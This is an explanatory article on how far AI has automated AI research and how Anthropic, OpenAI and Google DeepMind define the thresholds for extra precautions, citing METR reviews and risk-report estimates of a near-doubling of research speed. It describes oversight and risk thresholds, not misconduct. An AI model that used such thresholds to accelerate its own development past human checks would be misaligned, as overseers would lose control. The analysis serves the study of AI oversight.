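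Companies have reported giving AI more of the decisions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, and that Anthropic claims people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This percentage is easy to misread because some decisions matter much more than others. If a person decides to build a model that reasons at length, and an AI then makes 99 choices about how to train it, the person has made only 1 per cent of the decisions, even though all the others depend on that one.

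A few human decisions needn't slow research much. If people spend one day choosing a direction and AI takes three months to pursue it, automating the choice would save about 1 per cent of the total time. But if AI could do the three months' work in a day, the human choice would take up half of the total time. Whether people or AI set the direction therefore has a greater effect on the pace of research as the rest of the work speeds up.

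Measuring this change would require tracking many kinds of work separately. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, in six categories, and rated how far AI has automated each on a scale from 0 to 5. These ratings can show which tasks still depend on people, which a single speed-up figure can't. But they are judgements, and their average would be a poor measure of overall speed, since one unautomated task may hold up all the others.

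### What the companies' thresholds count

AI companies have policies that call for extra precautions when AI becomes able to advance AI research. If companies waited for full automation of that research, the precautions would start late. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before full automation.

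Anthropic's policy of July 2026 covers that possibility. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines two levels of ability to advance AI research. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, as indicated by either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

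Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also separates speed from automation. One level covers a model that the company has used to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. The other covers a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

These definitions give different answers in the same situation:

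| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Google DeepMind acceleration | Google DeepMind automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the programming, progress doubles, and people choose the direction | Yes | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| A new model could replace any research team, but nobody has used it for research yet | Yes, if the company expects progress to double | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, if the cost is comparable |
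| Progress doubles only because the company buys more computers | No | No | No | No | No |
| Research gets harder, and help from AI only keeps progress at its old pace | No | Possibly | No | No | No |

The last row shows a weakness of comparing progress with the past. If research would have slowed by half without AI, AI is doubling the pace even though the company is moving no faster than before. Comparing the current pace with the pace *without* AI avoids this problem, but nobody can observe the pace without AI directly. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in its August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains.

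The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of the time was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, although the policy treats 2 as a boundary.

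OpenAI's Critical level is much further away. METR (2026) judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol neither met it nor would enable fully automated AI research. Even the doubling at Anthropic would be far short of a fivefold acceleration. A company could therefore make years of extra progress with AI's help before reaching Critical, so any earlier warning has to come from the lower level, High. But High is defined by comparing AI with an assistant, and it doesn't distinguish a company that has become slightly faster from one whose progress is compounding.

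Anthropic's use of expected progress can give a warning sooner than waiting for observed progress. According to Cotra, the company said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. Expectations are hard for outsiders to check, and a more optimistic or pessimistic company could reach a different answer from the same data. But a policy that required clear proof of a doubling would still not have applied after a year of faster progress, because METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.
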